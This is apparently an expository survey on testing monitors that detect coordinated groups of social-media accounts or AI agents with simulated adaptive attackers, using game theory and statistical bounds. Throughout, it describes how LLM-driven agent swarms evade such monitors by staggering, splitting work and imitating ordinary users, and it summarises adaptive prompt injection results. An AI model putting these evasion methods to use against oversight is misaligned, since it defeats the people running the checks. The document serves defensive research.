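# Simulated groups of adaptive attackers as tests of group-level monitors

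## What group-level monitors look for and how attackers are simulated

A group-level monitor is a detector that scores a set of accounts or AI agents together rather than individually. It looks for campaigns, in which several accounts or agents act to serve one hidden aim. Researchers have built such monitors to find propaganda networks and cryptocurrency promotion schemes on social media and, more recently, to catch people who split a harmful job among several accounts with an AI company. These monitors are hard to test because real campaigns are not labeled, and the people behind them change their habits once a platform starts removing their accounts. Researchers therefore also build artificial attackers, often using language models as the account holders, let them adapt to the monitor, and count how many get through. How much researchers can learn about real attackers from that count depends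 heavily on how many different things the artificial ones try.

An invented example shows why monitors have to compare accounts. A regional forum has 10,000 active accounts. About twenty news articles circulate on it each evening, and a typical account shares one. Five accounts, with profiles of a nurse, a student, a retired teacher, a football fan and a shop owner, also share one article each evening. A moderator who read any one account's history would find nothing odd, but comparing the five would reveal that they all shared the same article as each other on six evenings in a row, and that each article attacked the same candidate.

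If accounts picked articles independently and at random, five given accounts would all pick the same article on a given evening with probability (1/20)⁴, or 1 in 160,000. But ten thousand accounts contain about 8 × 10¹⁷ different groups of five, so trillions of groups would agree by chance on any evening, and one evening's agreement is weak evidence of coordination. Agreement by the same five accounts on six evenings is much stronger evidence, because its probability is (1/20)²⁴, roughly 1 in 10³¹, and the expected number of groups that would do this by chance is far below one in a trillion. Real users are not independent, since they read the same outlets and join the same fan clubs, so much of the work in designing a monitor goes into distinguishing this kind of agreement from hidden coordination.

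### Two monitor designs

One common design builds a network that links accounts whose behaviour is improbably alike. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) described a general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that authentic users act somewhat independently, so a "surprising lack of independence" is evidence of coordination. The analyst first chooses a kind of trace that coordinated accounts might share, such as links, images, hashtags, account names or posting times, and connects each account to the traces it left. The analyst may give popular traces less weight, because many people mention the same celebrity without coordinating. The analyst then links the accounts directly to each other, with stronger ties between accounts that share more traces. Where ties are noisy, the analyst discards the weak ones; in a study of retweets about the Syrian civil war,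 Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5 percent. The remaining clusters are the suspected coordinated groups.

Monitors often look for accounts that act at nearly the same time, which is unlikely to happen by chance. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, and defined a coordination episode as at least *k* distinct agents acting on the same post or comment within Δ minutes. It linked agents who took part in the same episode and weighted each link by the number of episodes the pair shared. Pacheco and colleagues chose a 30-minute window to look for cryptocurrency schemes, because shorter windows produced too few matches and day-long windows produced many false ones. Other methods compare what the accounts do. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes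 a toolkit that searches for accounts that repost the same message, publish identical or similar text, share the same link or reply to the same post.

The network design detects coordination whether or not the accounts involved have bad intent. When Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that had posted the same sequence of hashtags on one day in October 2018, the largest cluster held 404 accounts. All of them had used an app that tweeted at President Trump after deaths from gun violence and argued for stricter gun laws. The coordination was real, but a platform looking for covert propaganda might well count the cluster as a false alarm.

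The other design combines weak signs of suspicion from many requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for requests to AI agents. An ordinary single-conversation monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A second program then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near one another, and adds it to the nearest cluster, whichever account it came from. Once the highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the collected requests together and judges whether they belong to one campaign. As an invented example, suppose the monitor refuses a lone request only at 0.8 and the cluster threshold is 1.2. Five requests that score 0.3 each would all pass individually, but if they land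 in the same cluster, their total of 1.5 triggers the joint review.

The designs miss different attacks. A monitor that links similar accounts into a network doesn't have to determine whether any single act is harmful, but it works only if the members resemble one another in the trace the analyst chose. Clustering can catch accounts that post at unrelated hours, provided that the pieces of the job are similar enough in content to be grouped together and that at least some of them look slightly suspicious.

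### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 of the forum's 10,000 accounts belong to campaigns, and a monitor flags 80 of these along with 198 of the 9,900 innocent accounts. Its recall, the share of attacking accounts it catches, is 80 percent, and its miss rate is 20 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent accounts it flags, is 2 percent. Even so, 198 of the 278 flagged accounts are innocent, so the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 29 percent. F1 combines recall and precision into one figure (twice their product divided by their sum) and is 0.42 here. On a test set of 100 attackers and 100 innocent accounts, the same monitor with the same error rates would have an F1 of 0.88. Two published F1 scores are therefore hard to compare unless the studies mixed attackers and innocent accounts in similar proportions.

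Detection rates also depend on whether accounts or campaigns are counted. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught when the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. A monitor with a 20 percent chance of catching each attacking account, independently of the others, has a 67 percent chance of catching at least one member of a five-account campaign. Whether that is a good result depends on what the platform can do with one caught member, especially whether it can use that account to find the rest.

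### The simulation loop

In a simulation of adaptive attackers, a group repeatedly acts, the monitor responds, the group receives some part of that response, and its members change what they do. For example, *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) placed 100 malicious agents among 900 benign ones in OASIS, a simulated social network in which language models play the users. At each time step, a recommendation system shows posts to the agents, a small random fraction of the agents become active, and the malicious ones try to spread false news stories. In one version, a leader agent assigns tasks to the group. In another, without a leader, each member recognises its partners' posts and decides whether to amplify or answer them.

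Ren and colleagues then tested several platform responses. In one set of runs, the platform attached a warning to every post by a malicious agent from the halfway point onwards. In another, the language model GPT-4 reviewed the agents' records every ten time steps, and the platform banned the agents that GPT-4 judged malicious. The attackers had no access to the moderation rules, but they could observe what any user could, including the warnings and the disappearance of their partners. After acting, each agent wrote a short assessment of what had worked, which the group could share.

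After the warnings appeared, the agents wrote many more new posts and worded them more carefully, and after bans, the remaining agents imitated ordinary conversation. The detector's accuracy fell from 94.7 percent in the second round of reviews to 91.3 percent in the tenth. A detector that flagged nobody would be right about 90 percent of the starting population, so the decline may well be more serious than it looks. The experiment is good evidence that simulated groups adapt, but it is only indirect evidence about monitors that score groups, because the reviewing model judged each agent by its own record.

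Ren's agents adapt by writing down a lesson and acting on it in the next round. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The attacker has a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. It plays many rounds and receives a numerical reward after each, and a training algorithm raises the probability of the actions that preceded higher-than-usual rewards. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, train simulated propaganda accounts this way. In the version where evasion is the only goal, an account receives +1 if the detector finally passes it and −1 if the detector flags it. With a miss rate of *m*, the average reward is *m* − (1 − *m*) = 2*m* − 1, so a higher reward means a higher miss rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers,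 that posting after short pauses gets past the detector 30 percent of the time and posting after long pauses 60 percent. The average rewards are −0.4 and +0.2. Because the account gets no reward for keeping a second method in reserve, training shifts it towards long pauses until it hardly ever tries short ones.

The members of a group can in principle change who does what, when they do it, and how they disguise it. Each simulation allows only some of these choices, and the attacker cannot learn a strategy that requires the others. Tian and Rizoiu's accounts choose the emotion of the next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, from ten seconds to a day. A separate language model, which does not learn during the game, turns these choices into text. Each round concerns a single account's history, so the attacker cannot learn to vary how work is divided among accounts. Mukherjee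 and colleagues partly allow for such variation by describing an attacker who adapts timing, group size and choice of targets, but they contribute a dataset and do not simulate that attacker.

### What the attacker can find out

How quickly a group adapts depends on what it learns from each attempt. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows. In a presentation that NIST hosts, Vassilev divides this knowledge into white-box, gray-box and black-box, or roughly full, partial, and little or no knowledge of the system under attack.

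An attacker with full access to a group-level monitor can watch its internal workings while trying out attacks. The human testers whom Brown and colleagues recruited had this access and could look up a request's suspicion score and the cluster it had joined. An attacker with partial knowledge might receive only the scores. These are still very useful because they distinguish an attempt that passed easily from one that nearly failed, so the attacker can tell which changes help even when every attempt passes.

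The least informed attacker learns only whether an account or a post survived. Mukherjee and colleagues consider this the realistic case. Their attacker does not know the full detection system but can observe whether a post becomes visible, draws replies or disappears. A removal reveals little about its cause. If a platform deletes five accounts on the same day, the operator loses them without learning whether the shared link, the matching hours of activity or the similar profile pictures led to their detection.

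Tian and Rizoiu's simulated attacker observes whether the detector keeps watching, but not its internal state, probabilities or decision boundary, which is close to what an outsider would know. But it can be flagged thousands of times and learn a little from each failure, while a real operator has to replace the flagged accounts. In this respect the simulation is probably a harder test for the monitor than a real attack would be, though less so if the real operator is patient and has a large budget, or has a source inside the platform.

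### Finding a weakness and bounding a threat

Researchers use simulated attackers for two purposes that require very different evidence. One is to show that a weakness exists, which takes only a single success. If one simulated group passes the monitor by staggering its posts, then staggered posting is a problem, however many other methods the simulation failed to try. The main worry is realism, because a simulated group may succeed only because the simulator gave it something that real attackers lack, such as free replacement accounts.

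The other use is to support a claim that no worse attack is likely, for example that the miss rate will stay below 15 percent whatever the attackers do. Let *S* be the set of strategies that real attackers could use and *T* the smaller set that the simulation tried. A strategy is a rule for dividing work, timing it and disguising it, so a thousand rewordings of one message count as one strategy. If real attackers could use everything in *T*, the highest miss rate over *T* cannot exceed the highest over *S*, so the simulation gives a lower bound on the worst case. Using that result as an upper bound requires arguing that *T* contains a strategy nearly as damaging as the worst one in *S*. This is a claim about coverage, the share of real attackers' strategies that the simulated population represents. Even high coverage may not be enough, because the missing few percent could include the one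 strategy that evades the monitor. Running the simulation longer does not help if the extra runs repeat strategies already in *T*.

Research on prompt injection shows how much a narrow test can understate the risk from attackers. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, to divert it from its user's task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attack templates with attacks that adjust to the defence. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average across defences, and the best adaptive attack 41.8 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Several defences that looked strongest against the templates let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. The paper also reports that training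 a defence on generated attacks leaves it brittle when the examples "lack strategy coverage". These experiments tested single agents, not groups, but the same reasoning applies to group-level monitors. A narrow set of simulated attacks can reveal weaknesses, but its success rate is not an upper limit on how often other attacks could succeed.

### The proposal in *Science*

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, makes the most prominent call for simulated attacks on group-level monitors. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. It points out that existing detectors mostly look for suspicious similarity between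 accounts, which agents could avoid by varying their posting rhythms and using local slang. Filippo Menczer, a co-author, also helped develop one of these detectors, the network method of Pacheco and colleagues.

Schroeder and colleagues argue for simulation because a live monitor works only if it accounts for tactics that attackers have not used yet. Archives of past campaigns are a poor guide to such tactics. Tian and Rizoiu found that detectors trained on one state's operations lose much of their accuracy on another's, even though no one in the archived data was trying to evade them. Defenders also cannot inspect a hostile swarm's decision-making, so simulation, Schroeder and colleagues write, "may be the only reliable window into how these systems behave". They propose placing AI agents in synthetic networks that copy a platform's connections, posting rhythm and recommendation rules,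 and using the resulting records to recalibrate detectors.

Schroeder and colleagues expect more from simulated stress tests in the accepted manuscript than in the version *Science* printed. The manuscript asks for tests "before each election" and wants them to map "persuasion ceilings". The printed version drops the electoral timetable and is more cautious about what repeated tests "could" do, but it still lists identifying the limits of the swarms' persuasive power among the benefits. Neither version explains how one would know that the simulated swarms had tried enough to establish such an upper bound. A limit on persuasion is also a different quantity from a detector's miss rate. Elsewhere in the article, Schroeder and colleagues are more modest about defence. They expect attackers to adapt, for instance by imitating the statistics of genuine grassroots movements, and they say technical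 measures should aim to raise attackers' costs, not to provide foolproof prevention.

The article by Schroeder and colleagues contains no experiment. They did not run a swarm against a detector, measure how many strategies a simulated swarm produces, or compare one with a real campaign, and they present the harms as conditional. In January 2026 there was little real activity to compare with. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a news item from UBC, a co-author's university, says full-scale swarms "remain theoretical". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an October study of African cases, still describes the full capabilities as emerging and recommends that researchers define observable signs of coordination, adaptation and task allocation. Until someone collects such signs from real operations, tests that use simulated swarms have to assume that these resemble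 real ones.

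## What theory says a finite set of attackers can bound

Game theory extends the argument about lower bounds to a platform that can choose among several monitors. In the game, an attacker chooses a strategy and a platform chooses a monitor. The attacker's payoff is the miss rate, here the share of campaigns that get through. The platform loses what the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum. The platform could win trivially by flagging everyone, so suppose it may use only monitors with a false-positive rate of at most 2 percent.

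In an invented example, a platform has two group-level monitors. The timing monitor links accounts that act at nearly the same time, and the content monitor links accounts that share the same material. Researchers have simulated two strategies. In a burst, the group's members post together but share different links, and in a stagger they share the same links many hours apart. The researchers have not tried a third strategy, the split, which divides the work among small cells that have little in common in timing or content.

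| Miss rate | Timing monitor | Content monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Burst | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Stagger | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Split (not simulated) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This calculation leaves out the split for now. If the platform always used the timing monitor, the attacker would always stagger and get through 70 percent of the time. If it always used the content monitor, the attacker would always use bursts and get through 60 percent of the time. The platform does better by choosing a monitor at random for each group of accounts it examines. If it chooses the timing monitor with probability *p*, it misses bursts at a rate of 0.1*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, and staggered campaigns at a rate of 0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Raising *p* lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the platform minimizes its worst-case miss rate by making the two equal. At *p* = 0.4, it misses 40 percent of campaigns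 of either kind. The attacker can guarantee the same 40 percent success rate by using each strategy half the time. Neither side can then improve by changing only its own mix, so the two mixes form a Nash equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0.40.

Adding the split raises the value to 0.60. The attacker can now get through 60 percent of the time whatever *p* is, and the platform can limit every strategy to that rate by keeping its old mix. The researchers' figure of 0.40 was correct for attackers who could only burst or stagger, but 20 points too low for attackers who could also split.

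As with a single monitor, leaving out attacker strategies can never raise the computed worst case, because adding strategies cannot lower the highest miss rate of any mix of monitors. Leaving out monitors can never lower the computed worst case, because the platform has fewer ways to respond. A simulation that restricts both sides may therefore give a result above or below the value of the full game. The result is guaranteed to be a lower bound on that value only if the list of monitors is complete.

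### Searching for the missing strategy

Researchers can use the double oracle method to find which strategies to add. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) described the method for a problem that resembles covert campaigning. A robot has to cross a mapped building while an opponent places hidden sensors to watch it. The method needs an oracle for each side, which is a procedure that returns a best response, the strategy that does best against a given opponent.

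The method starts with a small game containing one attacker strategy and one monitor. It solves that game to get a mix of strategies for the attacker and a mix of monitors for the platform. It then searches all strategies for the attacker's best response to the platform's mix, and all monitors for the platform's best response to the attacker's mix. It adds whatever it finds to the small game and repeats.

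The searches also bound the value of the full game. If no monitor in the full set can bring the miss rate below 0.20 against the attacker's current mix, the value is at least 0.20. If no attacker strategy in the full set can raise it above 0.70 against the platform's current mix, the value is at most 0.70. Starting the example with a burst and the timing monitor gives the following rounds.

| Round | Contents of the small game | Its value | Floor | Ceiling |
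|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Burst; timing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Burst, stagger; timing | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Burst, stagger; timing, content | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | All strategies; both monitors | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The search for the attacker's best response found the split, and it could establish the ceiling of 0.60 in round 3 only because it covered every strategy.

McMahan and colleagues proved that the method reaches an equilibrium of the full game if both sides have finitely many options and both oracles are exact. Every round that does not end the search adds at least one new option, so the search must eventually end in a finite game. It ends when neither side can find a better option outside the small game. The lower and upper bounds are then equal, and the small game's solution also solves the full game.

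The search often ends long before it has tried every option. On one map with 328 possible sensor placements, the method of McMahan and colleagues finished after 47 rounds. But in some games it has to try nearly all the options. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, constructed such a game, in which two players each name a number. The player with the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the highest number allowed, but the best response to the numbers tried so far is never more than one above the current highest, so the search climbs one step at a time. The players can name their numbers bit by bit, so a game with a short description can have an enormous number of options. With 20 bits there are about a million numbers, and a search from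 a random start needs on the order of a million rounds. This is a worst case, and Zhang and Sandholm note that practical searches usually take tens or hundreds of rounds.

For tests of monitors, the need for an exact best-response oracle is a much bigger obstacle than the number of rounds. McMahan and colleagues could find the opponent's best response by checking every sensor placement, but nobody has a complete list of what a propaganda operator might do.

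### What changes when the attackers are learned

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to games too large for exact search. Their version, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), replaces the oracle with a reinforcement learner. Each side begins with a single policy that acts at random. PSRO simulates every pairing of the current policies, records the average payoffs in a table, and uses the table to compute a mix of policies for each side. It then trains a new policy for each side against frozen opponents drawn from the other side's mix. The new policies join the population, PSRO simulates the missing pairings, and the cycle repeats.

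A weaker form of the guarantee still holds. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method, reports that PSRO with equilibrium mixes converges in a finite game, given enough rounds, if training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. An attacker population trained this way would eventually include the split if the learner had some chance of finding it. But the guarantee does not specify how many rounds are enough, so it cannot be used to decide when to stop. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that the reinforcement learning inside PSRO needs a great deal of data and may not find a high-quality response, especially in complex tasks.

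Suppose that in round 3 of the example the learner tries many kinds of burst and stagger but never finds the split. Nothing it tries gets through more than 40 percent of the time. The monitors cannot push that rate below 40 percent either, so the floor and the supposed ceiling meet, and the run looks as if it has converged. The ceiling is false because the split, the real best response, would have gotten through 60 percent of the time.

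Researchers usually track progress by regret, the amount a player could gain by switching to its best response. Regret is zero for every player at a Nash equilibrium (NE). Bighashdel and colleagues explain that when the best response is only approximate, the measured regret is a lower bound on the true one. They mention the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for a result that no available search can improve on, which they describe as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". Likewise, a report that a monitor withstood PSRO-trained attackers should be taken to mean only that training with the available resources did not find a way to beat it.

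Sometimes the learner cannot find the improvement, however long it trains. For example, the accounts that Tian and Rizoiu simulate have no way to divide work among themselves, so more rounds would not lead them to do it.

The guarantee also depends on the game being zero-sum. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the theory behind PSRO focuses on two-player zero-sum games and that its guarantees do not hold beyond them. The game would be zero-sum if both sides cared only about the miss rate, but real operators also want an audience, and a platform may care more about stopping a popular campaign than one that nobody reads. One can still look for equilibria when the game is not zero-sum, but there may be several with different miss rates, and the miss rate at one does not bound the miss rate at the others.

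Lanctot and colleagues identified another weakness that appears well before convergence. A policy trained only against the current equilibrium mix may do badly against opponents that the mix leaves out, so they gave every policy a minimum share of the mix. If researchers spread 10 percent of training evenly over ten policies, each policy appears at least 1 percent of the time. A detector trained this way is less likely to forget an attack that attackers have stopped using for a while, but it still trains only on attacks that a person or a learner has already produced.

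### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

Many simulations use a simpler procedure, training each side against the latest version of the other. In the example, this can go on forever without finding the split. A platform facing bursts adopts the timing monitor. The attacker responds by staggering, the platform moves to the content monitor, and the attacker goes back to bursts. Each change looks like progress to the side making it, while the miss rate swings between 0.1 and 0.7. The attacker never has to try the split, because staggering does better than the split against the timing monitor and bursts do as well as the split against the content monitor. Yet the split does the most damage against the platform's best mix of monitors, because it is fairly good against both.

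*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) showed that games in which both players have the same options can be divided into two parts. In the transitive part, every player has a rating, and the difference in ratings decides who wins. In the cyclic part, a player's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training against the latest opponent works if the transitive part dominates, since whatever beats the newest opponent will also beat the older ones. In a cyclic game, this training may produce no overall improvement.

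Cycles also limit what researchers can infer from the strategies they have. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better, and would have no reason to suspect that scissors existed. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude more generally that a strategy which looks inferior may belong to a cycle that researchers have only partly observed. They write that nobody can draw strong conclusions about a whole game from a finite population without further assumptions about the game.

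*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) shows how long the cycles can be in games with many moves. If both players can signal to each other for a while before the game is decided, each strategy can announce its identity in its opening moves, recognise its opponent from the opponent's moves, and then play on to win or lose according to any table the designer likes. Tic-tac-toe has room to signal about 5.58 bits, enough to set up any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. Go has room for at least 1,000 bits and therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Most of these strategies would be absurd ways to play, but they show that a full catalogue of strategies is infeasible even for games with simple and completely known rules.

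Czarnecki and colleagues were more optimistic about training than this suggests. They hypothesize that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the amount of cycling at that strength. The top is widest in the middle, and few cycles remain among the strongest strategies. A population needs to be large enough to get past the wide part, after which training keeps producing stronger strategies.

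They tested this by sampling about 1,000 agents for each of several games. Starting with a small population of the weakest agents, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Populations above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost all the experiments on games that people play. In the Disc game, a mathematical construction that is purely cyclic, no population size was large enough.

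Whether covert campaigns resemble chess or the Disc game is an open question, and the answer affects how large an attacker population should be. Colonel Blotto gives some reason for pessimism. In that game, each player divides a fixed budget among several areas and wins an area by putting more into it than the opponent, roughly as an operator spreads accounts over topics while a platform spreads its reviewers. Blotto was one of the exceptions that Czarnecki and colleagues found, because the number of strategies a player had to mix kept growing as play got stronger. Balduzzi and colleagues found that even a version with 10 coins and three areas, which has only 66 possible allocations, was highly cyclic.

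### Which kinds of variety count

Researchers who need a varied attacker population need a way to measure variety, and counting attackers is a poor one. Balduzzi and colleagues represent each player by its row of results against all the opponents. In the monitor example, a burst's row is (0.1, 0.6) and a stagger's is (0.7, 0.2). They call the set of all mixtures of these rows the gamescape, which is a line segment when there are two strategies.

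If neither monitor responds to slogans, a thousand bursts with different slogans would all have the row (0.1, 0.6), and the gamescape would not change. Adding a strategy with the row (0.4, 0.4) would not change it either, since an attacker can get the same results by flipping a coin between a burst and a stagger. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors. The table of results grows from three rows to four, but the gamescape is still the same triangle. The rank of the table, roughly the number of rows that one cannot get by combining the others, limits the dimension of the gamescape. Balduzzi and colleagues show populations of 40 agents whose gamescapes have only one or two dimensions.

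They also propose a measure called effective diversity, which ignores players that an equilibrium would never use. It multiplies the size of each win between players in the equilibrium mix by both players' shares of the mix, then adds up the results. In rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 1, each player makes up a third of the mix and there are three winning pairs, so effective diversity is 3 × 1/9, or one third. Adding the second pair of scissors leaves the total unchanged, because the two copies split scissors' third of the mix. If one player beats all the others, effective diversity is zero.

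A population with a score of zero can still give the correct value. In the monitor example, an attacker who can split has no reason to do anything else, so a population containing only the split would give the correct value of 0.60. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) states the exact condition. The regret of the best combination available in a small game reaches zero only when the small game contains all the strategies that some equilibrium of the full game uses. A narrow population can meet this condition even when a broad one does not.

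This also explains why maximising variety can go wrong. A strategy that gets past the timing monitor 5 percent of the time and the content monitor 30 percent of the time enlarges the gamescape, since no mixture of bursts and staggers has those results. But it poses no new danger, because a burst gets past both monitors more often. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for a population to get closer to the solution of the full game. It also warns that careless use of such a measure can reward a player for losing in unusual ways.

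Another of their objections, which matters even more for monitors, is that two different strategies may have identical rows only because researchers tested them against too few opponents. The thousand bursts with different slogans are equivalent for the timing and content monitors, but a monitor that reads the slogans might catch half of them. Researchers can therefore say only that variants of one strategy add nothing against the monitors they have tried.

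Yao and colleagues proposed measuring how much a new policy's behaviour differs from every possible mixture of the existing policies. Adding policies can only enlarge the set of these mixtures, and they proved that enlarging it never moves the population further from the solution. In their experiments, their method found strategies harder to exploit than those of earlier versions of PSRO. But *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports a method that beat it with the same computing budget on Leduc poker and several versions of the card game Goofspiel, and concludes that favouring diverse additions does not reliably improve a population by itself. Adding a diversity bonus to the newer method helped most in Leduc poker and gave small or inconsistent gains elsewhere.

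To work out how large a population has to be, Czarnecki and colleagues suggest sorting strategies into layers, which they call Nash clusters. The strategies used in an equilibrium form the top cluster; removing them and solving the game again gives the next cluster, and so on. They proved that if a population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population must come from a stronger cluster. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tested the idea with records of real games and found that the smallest population that trained successfully did not always match the size of the largest cluster, and that covering a full cluster did not guarantee a large enough population. Researchers can also sort only the strategies they have already found, so cluster sizes can show that a simulated population is narrow, but they are not evidence about strategies outside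 it.

### Bounds from counting

Some statistical bounds don't require a best response. Suppose a team runs 300 independent simulated campaigns and the monitor catches every one. If the true miss rate were θ, the chance of this would be (1 − θ)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when θ is 0.99 percent, so the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 1 percent. With *n* trials and no misses, the bound is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

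The team can also estimate the probability that the next campaign will use a type of strategy it hasn't seen. Suppose it runs 200 campaigns, sorts them by strategy, and finds that four types turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of that probability is 4/200, or 2 percent, because exactly four of the 200 campaigns have a type that doesn't appear among the other 199. This is an estimate, not a bound, and with only four such types the true figure could easily be twice as high. It also depends on how finely the team sorts the campaigns. Counting every change of slogan as a new type would make the probability look large for reasons that have little to do with strategy.

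Independence is hard to achieve. If the 300 campaigns came from ten separately trained attackers, each run 30 times and doing much the same thing every time, the team would effectively have ten observations, and the 95 percent bound would be about 26 percent instead of 1 percent. Training hundreds of attackers from different starting points would give a better bound than running a few attackers hundreds of times, but it would take far more compute.

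Even a valid bound applies only to the average miss rate over the campaigns the simulator tends to produce. Suppose that 1 simulated campaign in 200 uses a strategy the monitor never catches, and that the monitor catches everything else. The true miss rate in the simulator is then 0.5 percent. There is a 22 percent chance that 300 runs would include no miss, in which case the team would correctly report an upper bound of 1 percent. But a real operator who discovers the rare strategy will use it every time, and the monitor will miss all of that operator's campaigns.

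The Good–Turing estimate has the same limitation. A 2 percent chance of something new in the next simulated campaign does not mean that 2 percent of real strategies are missing. If the simulator cannot produce a split, it adds nothing to the count of types seen once, and the estimate still approaches zero as runs accumulate.

### What it would take to reach real attackers

One way to extend these bounds to real attackers is to assume that no strategy is more than *w* times as common among them as it is in the simulator. The monitor's average miss rate against real attackers is then at most *w* times its rate against simulated ones. If *w* is 10, the team's 1 percent becomes 10 percent, which might still be useful, but if *w* is 100, it becomes 100 percent, which is useless. The assumption also rules out any strategy that the simulator cannot produce. It may be defensible for careless spammers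 who reuse the same software for years, but adaptive attackers concentrate on whatever works, so making it for them comes close to assuming away the problem.

A more promising assumption concerns how damaging strategies are rather than how often attackers use them. Suppose that for every strategy real attackers could use, the simulation included one with a miss rate no more than 5 percentage points lower. Then the worst real miss rate is at most 5 percentage points above the worst simulated one, whichever strategies the attackers choose. The simulation can therefore omit a strategy if it includes another that the monitor misses nearly as often.

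Testing a finite set of attackers can bound the miss rate for untested ones if small changes in behaviour cause only small changes in the miss rate. For example, if an extra hour's delay never changed the miss rate by more than 5 points, testing delays at two-hour intervals would put the miss rate at any delay in the tested range within 5 points of a measured one. But many monitors have sharp cutoffs. With the 30-minute window that Pacheco and colleagues used for cryptocurrency schemes, accounts that act 29 minutes apart can count as coordinated, while accounts 31 minutes apart do not. The number of tests also multiplies with each feature the attacker can vary. Twelve settings for each of five features make 248,832 combinations, and these don't cover changes to any feature that nobody thought to include.

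Evidence about real behaviour could support either assumption. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) discusses auctions in which researchers restrict bidders to a simple family of bidding rules. It says that analysing the restricted game is directly relevant when those rules represent what bidders really do. Economists can check whether they do against records of bids, but records of covert campaigns are incomplete because the campaigns that evaded detection are the least likely to appear in them.

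A team can also narrow its claim enough to make an exact search possible. For example, if five interchangeable accounts each do one of three tasks in one of four time slots, there are only 4,368 ways to assign the work. The team can test them all and find the attacker's true best response. The highest miss rate it measures is then an upper bound, apart from measurement error, for groups that fit the description. With 20 accounts there are about 85 million assignments, and the team would have to rely on a learner again or find structure in the problem that lets it skip most of them.

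## Simulations of coordinated language-model attackers

Researchers can ask language models to choose how a group divides its work when there are too many possible divisions to test them all. A model can propose a plan for twenty accounts without searching through 85 million assignments, but it may propose much the same plan every time. Existing simulations provide some evidence on this, although most were designed to measure something else, such as how far a campaign's message spreads.

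In earlier simulations, the designers usually decided in advance how the attackers would work together. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) criticize several projects for this, including BotSim (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which language models ran a network of malicious social media bots. They also object that researchers often judged such simulations by narrow outcomes like engagement counts, which don't show how coordination develops. Their own simulation leaves more of the coordination to the agents.

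### Campaign agents who know their teammates

The main simulation by Orlando and colleagues puts 50 agents, all controlled by Llama 3.3 70B, on an imitation of Twitter/X. Each run lasts 50 time steps, and the team ran each version ten times. An earlier version of the paper (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) lists ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary users, half of whom share the campaign's politics and half of whom oppose them. The campaign agents promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they know at the start. They get feedback from how other users respond to their posts. The platform has no detector and removes no agents.

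The experiment compares three levels of coordination. At the lowest, each campaign agent's instructions state the goal but don't identify the other agents working towards it. At the next, the instructions also name the agent's teammates. At the highest, the teammates also hold a private discussion every five time steps. They receive a summary of how their posts performed, and each makes three recommendations. A separate coordinating agent tallies the recommendations and sends the five most common back to the group.

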